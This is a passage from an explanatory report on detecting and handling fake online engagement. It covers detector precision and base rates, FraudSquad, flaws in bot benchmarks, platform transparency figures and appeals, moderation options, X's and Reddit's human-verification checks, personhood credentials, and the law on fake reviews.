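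People also write many fake reviews. *Detecting AI-Generated Reviews for Corporate* lists AI systems and people who write in return for a reward as the two main sources of large-scale fake reviews. The Transparency Company, which uses software to find fake reviews, analysed 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services. According to ABC News, the company judged nearly 14% of them, or about 10 million, likely to be fake, and was highly confident that AI had written all or part of 2.3 million. Even if all 2.3 million were fake, they would make up less than a quarter of the suspected fakes. The company may have missed some AI-written reviews, and outsiders can't check its figures. Still, a site that removed only machine-written text could leave most of the fakes in place.

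Sherry He, who co-wrote the study of Amazon sellers, told reporters that platforms should look for patterns of bad behaviour instead of discouraging honest customers from using AI. Comparing the text of many comments can still help reveal such patterns, as with the repeated praise in the PromptPasta network. Text is much less useful for catching the reviewers Amazon sellers recruited on Facebook, because a detector would correctly classify anything they wrote themselves as human-written.

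## Combining the signals and setting a threshold

Most signals of fake engagement produce too many mistakes on their own, so platforms combine several and then decide how strong the evidence must be before they act. Both choices depend on how common the fakes are.

### Rare fakes and false alarms

Suppose a detector finds 90% of fake comments and wrongly flags 2% of real ones. It checks a million comments:

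| | 5% of comments are fake | 0.5% of comments are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fake comments | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Fake comments flagged | 45,000 | 4,500 |
| Real comments flagged | 19,000 | 19,900 |
| Precision | 70% | 18% |

The detector wrongly flags about the same number of genuine comments in both cases. But the second case has only a tenth as many fakes, so more than four out of five flagged comments are genuine. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, hides this problem. If 0.5% of comments are fake, a program that never flags anything is 99.5% accurate.

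A platform rarely knows its base rate, but it can estimate precision by having people check a random sample of flagged comments. If 300 out of 400 turn out to be fake, precision is about 75%, give or take four points. Recall is much harder to estimate. In the second case, the detector misses 500 fakes among the 975,600 comments it doesn't flag, so reviewers would have to read almost 2,000 unflagged comments, on average, to find one fake.

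### Adding a second signal

Now suppose the platform acts only when a second signal, with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate, flags the same comment. If the two signals' errors are independent, the second also flags 3,600 of the 4,500 fakes and about 199 of the 19,900 real comments. Precision rises from 18% to 95%, while recall falls from 90% to 72%.

The general rule uses odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × recall ÷ false positive rate

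The odds that a comment is fake start at about 1 to 199. Each flag multiplies those odds by its recall divided by its false positive rate, which is 0.90 ÷ 0.02 = 45 for the first flag and 0.80 ÷ 0.01 = 80 for the second. Together they raise the odds to about 18 to 1. Cutting false positives raises the odds far more than finding more fakes does. Perfect recall would raise the first multiplier only from 45 to 50, while halving the false positive rate would double it to 90.

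If the platform instead acted when either signal flagged a comment, recall would rise to 98%, but precision would drop to 14%.

In practice, the errors are rarely independent. When a fan club asks its members to defend a singer, they may post similar comments within the same hour, which could trigger both a text signal and a timing signal. Suppose that 4,000 of the 19,900 real comments flagged by the first signal come from such a club, and that the second signal flags 2,400 of those 4,000. The second signal's overall false positive rate could still be 1%, or 9,950 real comments. But both signals would now flag about 2,520 real comments instead of 199, and precision would be 59% instead of 95%. In the worst case, the first signal would also flag all 9,950, and precision would be 27%.

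A second signal helps most when its errors have different causes from the first's. Students on a campus network might share an internet address, and fans might post at the same time, but few honest people do both while posting the same message.

User reports are another possible signal. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) used data from a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network with 80 bots trained to spread opinions while avoiding detection. Combining people's reports with AI predictions worked better than either alone. But the quality of the reports varied greatly, with native English speakers achieving an F1 score of 0.52 at spotting bots and other participants 0.15. Only 86 of the 225 recruits participated actively, so differences between groups are uncertain.

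### FraudSquad

Requiring two flags discards information, because a comment that barely triggers both signals counts the same as one that triggers both strongly. A model can instead learn from all the evidence together. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Spam Reviews by Integrating Language Model Embeddings*, built such a system, FraudSquad, to combine the text of reviews with the connections between them:

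1. **Link the reviews.** FraudSquad links two reviews if the same user wrote both. It also links reviews of the same product that gave the same number of stars or appeared in the same month.
2. **Convert the text.** The language model BERT turns each review into an embedding.
3. **Add known labels.** More numbers mark each review as normal, fraudulent or unknown. During training, FraudSquad hides the labels of the reviews it is learning to classify, so it can't simply look up the answers.
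4. **Share information.** Each review receives information from the reviews linked to it. FraudSquad does this twice, so a label can affect reviews two links away.
5. **Compute a score.** A small neural network estimates the probability that each review is fraudulent.

In the fourth step, FraudSquad gives some neighbours more weight than others. It calculates a score s for how relevant each neighbour is, then sets the neighbour's weight to:

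eˢ ÷ the sum of eˢ for all neighbours

Three neighbours with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would get weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. Another learned setting controls how much of the review's own information to keep.

FraudSquad can learn from very few labels because they spread along the links. In most tests, the researchers trained it on 1% of the reviews. For the Amazon datasets, that is about 890 reviews, of which around 25 would have been fake. They also set aside 9% for validation, which needs labels too, so a platform copying this set-up would have to label about 10%.

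No public dataset was designed for this task, so Liu and colleagues made three. They started with 86,758 Amazon reviews from 2022 and had three language models each write about 2,500 positive reviews for 500 poorly rated products. To simulate hijacked accounts, they assigned the fakes to existing reviewers, two per account. Fakes made up 2.8% of each dataset. The researchers also tested FraudSquad on human-written spam from Yelp and a Chinese question-and-answer site.

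Each cell shows precision, then recall:

| System | Qwen2 fakes | Llama 3 fakes | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) fakes | Yelp | Chinese site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (text only) | 48%, 56% | 69%, 57% | 76%, 58% | 13%, 2% | 33%, 5% |
| GTAN (graph and hand-designed features) | 45%, 48% | 63%, 68% | 65%, 69% | 21%, 24% | 70%, 61% |
| DGA-GNN (graph and hand-designed features) | 36%, 43% | 78%, 81% | 22%, 17% | 21%, 9% | 47%, 57% |
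| FraudSquad (text and graph) | 92%, 99% | 91%, 98% | 89%, 96% | 34%, 38% | 99.9%, 88% |

FraudSquad's results on the Amazon data were close to the best possible. The researchers flagged the 3% of reviews with the highest scores, and since only 2.8% were fake, precision could not have exceeded about 93%. A fixed quota like this works only if the platform can estimate the base rate well. If just 0.5% of reviews were fake, flagging 3% would limit precision to 17%, however good the ranking was.

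The simulation probably made the fakes easier to find than they would be on Amazon. Every fake gave five stars and appeared within five days of the product's first real review, so FraudSquad's links would connect most fakes for the same product. In each dataset, a single language model also wrote all the fakes from the same kind of instructions.

About two-thirds of the Yelp reviews that FraudSquad flagged were ones Yelp had recommended. These count as mistakes, but some may be fakes that Yelp's filter missed, because the labels come from that filter and nobody knows which reviews were really fake.

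The evidence that the graph helps is stronger. Removing it made the results worse on all five datasets, especially for human-written spam. Adding the hand-designed features that older systems use made little difference on most of the datasets.

Later systems also use timing. *TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) combines text, connections and the intervals between actions to find fake profiles that manipulate recommendation systems. It averaged an F1 score of 0.87 across five types of attack and four datasets. On one type of attack, it beat the best text-only detector by about 11 percentage points.

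### Why simple rules do well on bot datasets

A detector's published accuracy may reflect its test data more than the quality of the detector. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, examined widely used collections of Twitter accounts labelled as bots or humans. They built decision trees limited to four yes-or-no questions per account and compared them with the best published detectors.

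A neural network had achieved almost perfect results on cresci-2017, one of the most popular datasets. But a single question, such as whether the account had tweeted the word "earthquake", was enough to classify 98% of the accounts correctly. The dataset's human accounts came from earlier research on natural disasters, so the word identified them for a reason unrelated to how bots behave.

Other datasets had similar flaws. On twibot-2020, checking only whether Twitter had verified an account gave 82% accuracy, five percentage points below the best detector. The search for accounts had started from well-known verified users, and verified accounts were automatically labelled as human.

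The researchers then trained a more complex model on all but one of the datasets and tested it on the one left out. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots and the share of humans classified correctly, so guessing would score 50%. On seven of the ten datasets, the model scored between 52% and 62%. The other three shared data or collection methods with the training datasets. The model used only basic counts, such as followers and tweets, so a detector with richer data might do somewhat better.

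Even datasets of the same type of bot differed. Asking one question about a purchased fake follower was enough to identify, with 97% accuracy, which of two collections it came from. A detector trained on one seller's accounts may therefore mostly learn to recognise that seller's accounts.

The mix of accounts in cresci-2017 is also misleading, because about three-quarters of them are bots. A detector with 98% recall and a 2% false positive rate would have a precision above 99% on that dataset, but only about 20% on a site where 0.5% of accounts were bots.

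Hays and colleagues advised researchers to explain how they collect and label accounts, and to test simple models alongside complex ones. If a one-question rule works almost as well as a neural network, the dataset is probably too easy. They did not recommend using their own simple rules to find bots.

### What newer tests do differently

Newer datasets are much larger. TwiBot-22 has close to a million labelled accounts, according to *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026). But Hays and colleagues expected little benefit from collecting more data in the same way, and some researchers have instead changed how they test.

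One approach is to train a detector on one community and test it on others. *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery* (2025) reports that graph-based detectors trained only on labelled examples transferred poorly. They did better when they first learned general patterns from all the communities' data without using labels. This requires data from the new community, which a platform would have but an outside researcher might not. *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026) describes several other ways to adapt detectors and notes that results can worsen when topics, platforms or collection times change, as well as when the bots do.

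Another improvement is to test on a realistic share of bots, though this is difficult with existing datasets. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) balanced the bots and humans in its BotSim-24 training data but kept the original proportions in the test data to reflect real use. Balancing meant removing bots, so bots must have outnumbered humans in the original data, which is probably not the case on most platforms.

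Researchers have also begun to check calibration, which is whether a detector's scores match real probabilities. For example, about 90% of the comments scored at 90% should be fake. *CSC* (2026) reports the usual F1 scores along with expected calibration error, which measures the gap between a detector's scores and the actual share of fake comments.

A detector's scores can be very misleading when they are calibrated for the wrong mix of fake and real comments. Suppose a detector learned from equal numbers of each, and its scores are well calibrated for that mix. On a site where 0.5% of comments are fake, a comment that scores 90% has only about a 4% chance of being fake, because the starting odds of being fake are 1 to 199 instead of 1 to 1.

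### A threshold for each action

Once the scores are reliable probabilities, a platform can set a threshold according to the harm each kind of mistake would do. Xiong and colleagues describe the basic trade-off: missed fakes let harm spread, but false accusations reduce users' trust. Acting does more good than harm on average when the probability that an item is fake is above:

harm of a false accusation ÷ (harm of a false accusation + harm of a missed fake)

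If hiding a real reply is as harmful as leaving a fake one visible, the platform should hide replies that are more than 50% likely to be fake. If closing a real person's account is 50 times as harmful as leaving a fake one open, it should close only accounts that are more than about 98% likely to be fake. These weights are value judgements that a detector can't supply.

Closing an account also needs a higher threshold because honest people have many chances to trigger a false alarm. An honest user who posts 100 comments a year has an 87% chance of getting at least one flagged by a detector with a 2% false positive rate, if the detector's errors are independent. If one flagged comment were enough to close an account, the platform would soon lose most of its active users.

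The platform can send cases between the two thresholds to human reviewers. X's *DSA Transparency Report* describes a similar arrangement, in which a model's past accuracy helps determine whether X acts automatically or has a person check first.

But reviewers' time is limited. At two minutes each, checking the 24,400 comments flagged by the first detector in the earlier example would take more than 800 hours, compared with about 127 hours for the 3,799 flagged by both signals. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models can help by summarising evidence and drafting explanations for users. For fake engagement, that evidence needs to include the account's behaviour as well as its comments.

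### What platforms report about their errors

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish error rates for automated moderation, as the European Commission's *DSA brings transparency* explains. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures for the second half of 2025. They cover all kinds of moderation, so they do not show how well platforms detect fake engagement in particular:

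| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

YouTube's figures for user content show that accuracy can be a poor measure of detection. Its automated systems were almost 99% accurate but caught only about one in 670 violations. Both figures can be correct if only about 1% of the content broke the rules.

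The platforms also seem to have measured different things. Social Media Today reports that TikTok's automated systems handled 93.8% of the violating content the platform acted on, with no human review. TikTok's recall is also 93.8%, which suggests that it is based only on violations the platform eventually caught, like Meta's 99.9% figure for fake accounts.

Snapchat reported 94% precision, 95% recall and 84% accuracy, but these figures can't all describe the same set of decisions. With precision and recall that high, accuracy would have to be at least about 90%.

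Platforms are supposed to report these results by language, which would help show whether they wrongly flag speakers of some languages more often. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven, while Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead.

### What appeals show

Appeals provide some evidence from outside the detection system. The European Commission says that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users challenged through internal appeals since the Act took effect. Maynard's *DSA appeals* puts the share at about four in ten for the second half of 2025, although platforms define complaints differently. Tumblr users won 42% of appeals, or 47% excluding duplicates, according to its owner, Automattic.

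These percentages measure how often platforms reverse appealed decisions, not how often moderation as a whole is wrong. If a platform removes 100,000 comments, receives 5,000 appeals and reverses 1,500 decisions, it has reversed 30% of the appealed decisions but only 1.5% of all removals. The true error rate could be higher than 1.5%, since many people never appeal, or lower if sellers of fake accounts win some appeals by lying.

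Users can also take cases to independent dispute bodies. According to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving major platforms and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved.

Some users win appeals only because the platform supplies no evidence. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) says that in the vast majority of account suspension cases, platforms are unable or unwilling to provide the content the Centre needs for a review. The Centre then rules in the user's favour by default. Courthouse News reports that platforms often blame "operational limitations".

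Platforms may have good reason to keep some detection methods secret, since sellers could use the details to avoid getting caught. But this secrecy makes it especially hard for outsiders to check account closures, the penalty that most needs a low error rate. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that the Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's moderation decisions, will for the first time examine Meta's approach to disabling accounts.

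## Challenging, hiding, discounting and removing

A platform can do more than delete an account or comment it suspects is fake. Mild responses suit weak evidence because the platform can easily reverse them if it is wrong. They also reveal less about how it detects fakes than closing accounts does. Someone who runs hundreds of accounts can compare the closed ones with the rest and try to work out what exposed them.

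| Action | What speaks for it | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Rank lower | A mistake costs an honest user some readers but not their say | Almost nothing, because genuine comments sink too |
| Hide | Readers no longer see the comment | Nothing at first, though a look from another account reveals it |
| Leave out of the score | Corrects the score and keeps the evidence open to readers | Which items the site distrusts, but not why |
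| Label | Lets readers judge for themselves | How the site has classified the account or business |
| Stop payments | Removes a motive | Often the exact rule, since creators need to know it |
| Demand proof of a person | Lets an honest user clear up a mistake quickly | That something about the account looked automated |
| Suspend | Ends everything the account does | That the platform caught the account, and roughly when |

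The order is only rough. A public warning can hurt a restaurant more than losing a week-old account hurts an engagement seller.

X's policy on fake accounts and engagement, *Authenticity* (2025), includes most of these actions. X may lock a suspicious account until its user provides a phone number or solves a puzzle. It can also keep posts out of search results and recommendations, switch off features, or make the user delete posts. X permanently suspends accounts the first time it detects a severe violation, but it may let someone with too many accounts choose one to keep.

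A platform reveals less about how it detects fake accounts if it waits and closes many at once, because the operator can't connect the closures with any particular action. But the fakes stay in place while it waits, and half of the Amazon sellers' review campaigns lasted six days or less, so many could end before the platform acts. One compromise is to stop counting suspicious engagement right away and close the accounts later. This works best for scores that only the platform's software uses. If a public like counter stops rising, the seller will notice, and if the platform keeps displaying the fake likes, readers will still believe them.

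### Ranking lower and hiding

LinkedIn chose the mildest option for suspected AI-generated comments. It now ranks them lower when it sorts comments by relevance, which is the default view (Hutchinson, 2026, *LinkedIn cracks down on AI-generated comments*). It also now notifies people only about comments it considers high-quality. In November 2026, its chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, said the changes had cut views of "slop comments" by more than 20% in tests and would soon reach everyone.

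Even a cut of that size could leave nearly 80% of the views. LinkedIn did not explain how it identified the comments counted in this figure. If it used its own classifiers, the figure leaves out every comment they missed.

A short comment's wording is weak evidence that it is fake, so ranking the comment lower is a sensible response. Real members who use AI to phrase their own opinions would lose some readers, but people could still find their comments by scrolling further.

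Moving a comment to the bottom of the page protects readers better than it protects scores. The comment still adds one to the comment count, and a company that measures sentiment across all comments will still include it. An AI tool that reads only the top few comments would be less likely to pick it up.

X can hide a post everywhere except on its author's profile. The author may not notice for some time, so an operator of fake accounts may keep writing posts that hardly anyone sees. But an honest user who doesn't know about the restriction can't appeal against it. The EU's Digital Services Act therefore requires platforms to give users reasons when they hide or demote a post. It makes an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which covers ordinary spam. Political astroturfing may not qualify, because it isn't commercial content in the usual sense.

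### Reviews that don't count

Yelp's software decides which reviews to recommend. Yelp leaves the others out of the star rating and moves them to a separate list, which readers can open from the business's page. Yelp can move a review back if it later learns more about the reviewer. Because Yelp doesn't delete these reviews, readers can also judge whether the software was fair.

Excluding an honest review can distort a rating as much as including a fake one. For the restaurant whose 20 reviews average 3.2, mistakenly excluding one honest one-star review would raise the average to 3.32 and the displayed rating to 3.5 stars. Adding one fake five-star review would raise the displayed rating by the same amount.

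When a site deletes fake reviews and recomputes the score, the result depends on how many fakes it found. In the earlier example, 36 fakes raised a product with 50 genuine reviews from 3.8 stars to 4.3. If the site removes 18 of them, or half, the average falls only to 4.12, so nearly two-thirds of the increase remains. This happens because each remaining fake carries more weight when there are fewer reviews in total.

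A site can also count each review in proportion to the probability that it is genuine. Suppose its detector gives the 50 genuine reviews a 95% chance of being real and the 36 fakes a 10% chance. The weighted average is:

(50 × 0.95 × 3.8 + 36 × 0.10 × 5) ÷ (50 × 0.95 + 36 × 0.10) ≈ 3.9

Weighting each review by how likely it is to be genuine avoids a sharp cut-off between reviews that count fully and those that don't count at all. It works only if the probabilities are accurate, and a business would struggle to check a score it couldn't reproduce from the star ratings on the page.

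None of these corrections punishes the business that bought the reviews. If the worst outcome is losing the fake stars, a business risks little by buying them. Yelp therefore also posts public warnings on the pages of some businesses that it catches trying to buy reviews. When it introduced the warnings in 2012, each stayed up for 90 days. Google has promised the UK's competition regulator that it will use warnings too.

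A platform needs stronger evidence to issue a warning about a business than to exclude a review. A competitor could buy obvious fakes for a rival to get it a warning, so a burst of suspicious praise doesn't prove that the owner paid for it. A message in which the owner offers money for reviews is much better evidence. Publishing that message reveals nothing about the detection software, because the owner already knows what it says.

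### Labels and lost income

Some platforms label automated accounts instead of banning them. X's *Developer Agreement* requires these accounts to carry a label. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) reports that Reddit began putting an [App] label on the profiles of automated accounts on 31 March 2026. Developers can register their software to receive the label.

Engagement sellers will not register their bots, so the labels mainly identify legitimate ones. This still helps platforms by reducing the number of false alarms they have to sort through. But a label can also mislead. Under Reddit's rules, a volunteer moderator who uses a script for routine work might get an [App] label even though she writes all her own comments.

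Meta has instead introduced a badge for Facebook users who verify themselves with a selfie, to counter scammers who use generative AI (Smith, 2026, *Meta launches new Facebook Verified badge for actual, real humans*). The badge helps readers only if they become more careful with accounts that lack one, but many honest people will never apply.

Stopping payments works on people who earn their money from the platform. X shares revenue with some of its users, which gives them a reason to collect replies by any means. In July 2026, Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced that anyone who solicited engagement three or more times would lose this income, and that X would consider suspending the account. Bier's example was "I'll follow everyone who replies". *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X uses its AI system, Grok, to find the offenders. When X finds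 a copied post, it credits the revenue-earning views to the original author instead of the copier.

In its announcement, X told creators exactly where the limit was, including that this penalty starts only with the third offence. X had little choice, since a rule meant to change people's behaviour has to be public. The rule does not affect sellers whose customers pay outside X.

### X's removals in 2026

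X announced two large removals in the summer of 2026. In July it removed 42,000 accounts that used AI to reply to people. *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (The News International, 2026) quotes Bier's reason that engaging with users "without a human in the loop" ran counter to X's mission. One user welcomed the removal but thought there were millions more. *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (Montti, 2026) reports that X posted live updates on the campaign for 24 hours. Such updates are useful to researchers, but the people who run the chatbots can also read them.

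In August X said it had identified a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, which it suspected was Chinese. Around 200 of them had posted against AI data centres in the United States, claiming that the centres raised household electricity bills and strained the grid. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* points out that X did not describe what the other accounts were doing, who ran them, how it had linked them to China or how many people they had reached. X said it had suspended the accounts that broke its rules, which may not have been all 200,000.

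OpenAI had reported a similar operation in June, which makes X's account more plausible but does not show that the same people were responsible. Many real Americans also worry about data centres and electricity prices, as X acknowledged when it called the debate legitimate. Without figures for how many people the 200 accounts reached, nobody outside X can tell whether they affected the debate.

Outsiders could check some of this if they had the names of the accounts. Anyone can see that X has suspended a particular account, and archived posts may show what it was doing beforehand. The researchers who studied Chinese-language spam on X had made their own list of accounts first, so they could check how many X had suspended. Outsiders can't check a total such as 42,000 this way, and it doesn't show how many of the accounts were automated or how many similar ones remain.

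Large removals can also catch honest users. PiunikaWeb (2026) describes a wave of action against "inauthentic behaviors" on X in March, in which many users said they had done little more than like and repost. Bier later confirmed that a bug in a spam filter had wrongly flagged some accounts for about 12 hours. Users complained that X rejected their appeals almost instantly and with vague explanations. Constantin (2026) reports that Meta's AI moderation has also deleted Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that users can often appeal only through more AI.

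Suspending an account ends its activity but doesn't stop its operator from opening another. At the 2025 average of ten cents each, phone verifications for 42,000 new X accounts would cost $4,200. The operator's total loss is larger, since phone verification is only one expense. The platform must also decide what to do with the suspended accounts' likes and follows, which can stay in the counts.

### Three ways to check for a person

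If replacement accounts are cheap, a platform can require proof of something harder to replace, such as a living person. In October 2026, X introduced liveness checks for accounts it suspects of being bots. X's help page, as quoted in MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026), describes the trigger as "unusual or automated-looking activity". This warns the user without revealing which activity triggered the check.

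The user can submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint checks. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X adds liveness check to counter bots* that X also plans to let people wave a hand in front of the camera, which could be less intrusive.

People often confuse liveness checks with two stricter kinds of test:

| Test | Question it answers | What it stops | What gets past it |
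|---|---|---|---|
| Liveness check | Is a living person here now? | Software running with nobody present | One person who passes it for many accounts |
| Identity check | Is this the person in the document, photos or earlier scan? | Hijackers, and many buyers of verified accounts | Someone who posts paid reviews from their own account |
| Personhood credential | Has this person already used their one credential here? | One person with many accounts | Many real people who each rent out one account |

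**Liveness checks** test whether the face, finger or voice at the sensor belongs to a living person who is physically present (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining liveness detection*). According to *What Is Liveness Detection?* by iDenfy, a company that sells such checks, neural networks examine the image's optics and texture for signs of a photo, a screen or a mask. They don't compare the face with any other, so a photograph of a face can match a passport perfectly and still fail the check.

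Face ID and Touch ID compare the user with the face or finger stored on the device, but X learns only whether there was a match. One person with several phones could pass on all of them, so a platform also needs to limit how often it accepts the same device or person. Google sets limits in its own checks. Its *Take steps to gain access to certain features and services* tells users to switch to another device if theirs has been used for too many verifications. Anyone who fails two selfie videos must wait 30 days before trying again.

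A liveness check can accept a fake or reject a real person, but people who refuse to take it may matter more than either error. Suppose a platform challenges 100,000 accounts, of which 70,000 are fake and 30,000 are real. If 5% of the fakes pass, the platform catches the other 66,500. If a fifth of the real users ignore or refuse the request, and the check wrongly rejects 2% of the rest, the platform loses 6,000 real users who never took the check and only 480 who failed it.

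These figures are invented, but they show why a challenge is usually better than immediate suspension, which would have removed all 30,000 real users. They also suggest that a platform should explain the request well and allow plenty of time, and not focus only on the software's accuracy.

**Identity checks** compare the user with a record. Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to confirm your identity?* describes one that turns a selfie into an embedding and compares it with embeddings of the user's profile photos. A match usually takes a minute. Users who don't want facial recognition may go through a manual review or confirm their identity another way. Meta says it deletes the embeddings right after the comparison.

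This should stop a hijacker, whose face won't match the owner's, and the operator of a fake profile with stolen photos. It is less useful for people who never post pictures of themselves, and it does not show that the name on the account is real.

**Personhood credentials** aim to limit the number of accounts per person without revealing who anyone is. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, discuss them as privacy-preserving tools for distinguishing who is real online. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes three parties: the user, an issuer that provides the credential, and the sites that accept it. A typical system works like this:

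1. The user proves to the issuer that they are a real person, perhaps with an official document or an iris scan.
2. The issuer checks that it hasn't already given this person a credential, then stores one on their phone.
3. When a site asks for proof, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation that convinces the site that the credential is valid without revealing anything else about it.
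4. The phone also sends a code that stays the same whenever the person uses that site but is different on every other site.

The code lets a site refuse a second account from the same person. Because a person's code differs from site to site, two sites can't compare codes to find out that they share a user.

### Reddit's choice of checks

Reddit announced its own plan to verify that users are human on 25 March 2026. Its rival Digg had shut down earlier that month after failing to contain bots, according to PYMNTS's *Reddit Wants Users to Prove They Are Human*. Reddit was already removing an average of 100,000 bot accounts a day, though some may have belonged to operators whose earlier accounts it had removed.

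Reddit said it would ask for proof that a person runs an account only when the account's behaviour looked automated, and that such requests would be rare. Accounts that can't pass may face restrictions. Chief executive Steve Huffman wrote that the aim was to confirm that "there is a person behind the account, not who that person is", as quoted in Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026).

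PPC Land (2026) describes the three methods that Reddit was considering:

- **Passkeys** are login keys stored on a device or in a password manager. They require a physical action, such as touching a sensor, which suggests that a human was involved. They don't show whether one person is using them for many accounts.
- **Biometric services** such as World ID can show that each account belongs to a different person without giving Reddit a name. Huffman favoured this approach.
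- **Government ID**, checked by another company, would apply only where the law requires it, as in the United Kingdom and Australia. Reddit called this the least secure, least private and least preferred option.

The first method is easy for honest users but does little to stop a seller with staff. World ID would be a much greater obstacle, though people would have to trust a company with a scan of their eyes. Reddit's plan makes sense if it uses passkeys for mildly suspicious accounts and saves stronger proof for accounts that keep behaving like bots, but Reddit did not commit to that order.

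Reddit also decided not to ban AI-written text across the site, although individual communities can. It cares whether a person is responsible for the account. This policy would therefore not stop a verified user who is paid to post AI-written praise, though another rule or a moderator might.

In October 2026, Huffman announced that Reddit would become a "primarily logged-in experience" (McKay, 2026, *Reddit Will Force Users to Log In Soon*). A key reason was to curb unauthorised scraping and automated traffic, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026). Requiring a login makes visitors easier to track and limit, but it does not prove that they are people, since software can use an account too. It may also make it harder for outside researchers to look for fake comments.

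### Anonymity, exclusion and rented accounts

Many people have good reasons to hide their identity, including activists, whistleblowers and people discussing an illness. A selfie video could expose them if the platform kept it and someone stole it or a court demanded it. After Reddit's announcement, several users said they would leave if the site made ID checks mandatory.

Proof of personhood doesn't have to involve a name. Reddit says it will design its checks so that it never receives users' identity information. Zero-knowledge proofs can provide the same protection without requiring users to trust the site. But users still have to trust the issuer, which may hold biometric data or documents and could come under government pressure. Deleting the data after the check reduces that risk, although users can rarely confirm that a company has done so.

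Verification can also shut out people who have no smartphone or documents, or whose faces the software handles badly. One woman described in the discussion of Reddit's plan lost her Instagram account after the system classified her as a bot. She sent videos of herself but did not get the account back, and she found no human to appeal to. Malicious reports could make such cases more common. Reddit treats user reports as a sign that an account may be a bot, so a group could report people with unpopular opinions until Reddit asked them to prove they were human.

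Offering several ways to pass would help, as Meta does with its manual reviews. But each additional issuer of personhood credentials makes it easier for one person to hold more than one. Someone with a passport who has also had an iris scan could get two credentials from issuers that don't share records. If a site accepted three such issuers, one person could open up to three accounts. That is probably an acceptable tradeoff on a site where sellers need thousands of accounts, but less so in a close online vote.

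Rented accounts are a harder problem, because a real person can pass the test and then let a seller use the account. X bans even temporary transfers of accounts, but it has to detect a transfer before it can enforce the ban. FACEIT, a platform for competitive video games, requires a new selfie scan when a verified account behaves suspiciously. FACEIT's *Verification Selfie Recheck Guide* explains that the scan must show the same person who originally verified the account. Until it does, the user can't join a match. FACEIT's *Verification Selfie Recheck FAQ* lists sudden changes of region as one trigger, but FACEIT keeps the exact criteria secret so that people can't adapt to them.

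A repeat check stops a buyer who has lost contact with the account's original owner, but not a renter whose owner will take a new selfie whenever asked. It also requires the platform to keep a record of the person's face, which makes the anonymity problem worse.

Personhood credentials wouldn't prevent renting either, but they would make it more expensive. If people rented out their accounts for $5 each, a seller would pay $5,000 for 1,000 of them, compared with $80 for 1,000 Facebook phone verifications. Reusing the accounts for 100 customers would reduce the added cost to $50 per 1,000 likes, but it would also expose them to lockstep detection. An extra $5 would hardly deter a restaurant that needs only one fake review to gain half a star.

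The stronger deterrent is that a person can't easily replace a credential. If a site bans someone for renting out an account, it can recognise their code and refuse them a new account. But this could also keep an honest user who was banned by mistake off the site for good. Today, that user can usually start again with another phone number.

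## Legal liability of buyers, sellers, toolmakers and platforms

Regulators can go after a business that buys fake reviews, even if every review came from a real customer with a normal account. How far they can go depends on the country:

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | Liable for reviews, likes and followers they knew or should have known were fake | Liable for commissioning fake reviews or hiding that they paid for them | Liable for commissioning false reviews or endorsements |
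| Sellers | Liable for selling fake reviews, and for likes and followers they knew or should have known were fake | Liable for offering businesses fake reviews | Liable for submitting false reviews or endorsements |
| Toolmakers | Probably liable only if they have reason to know that customers will deceive people | Possibly liable if they offer the tool to businesses for this purpose | No specific ban |
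| Platforms | Mostly immune for what users post | Must take reasonable steps against fake reviews | Must act on illegal content they know about, and the largest must also reduce manipulation |

### Buyers and sellers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has had a rule on reviews and testimonials since 21 October 2024. It could already sue over deceptive reviews, but the rule lets it go straight to federal court and seek civil penalties, as National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) explains. The rule bans six practices:

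- writing, buying or selling fake reviews
- paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative
- posting reviews by company insiders without disclosing the connection
- running a supposedly independent review site that the company controls
- suppressing reviews through intimidation, or showing only the good ones as if they were all of them
- buying or selling fake indicators of social media influence

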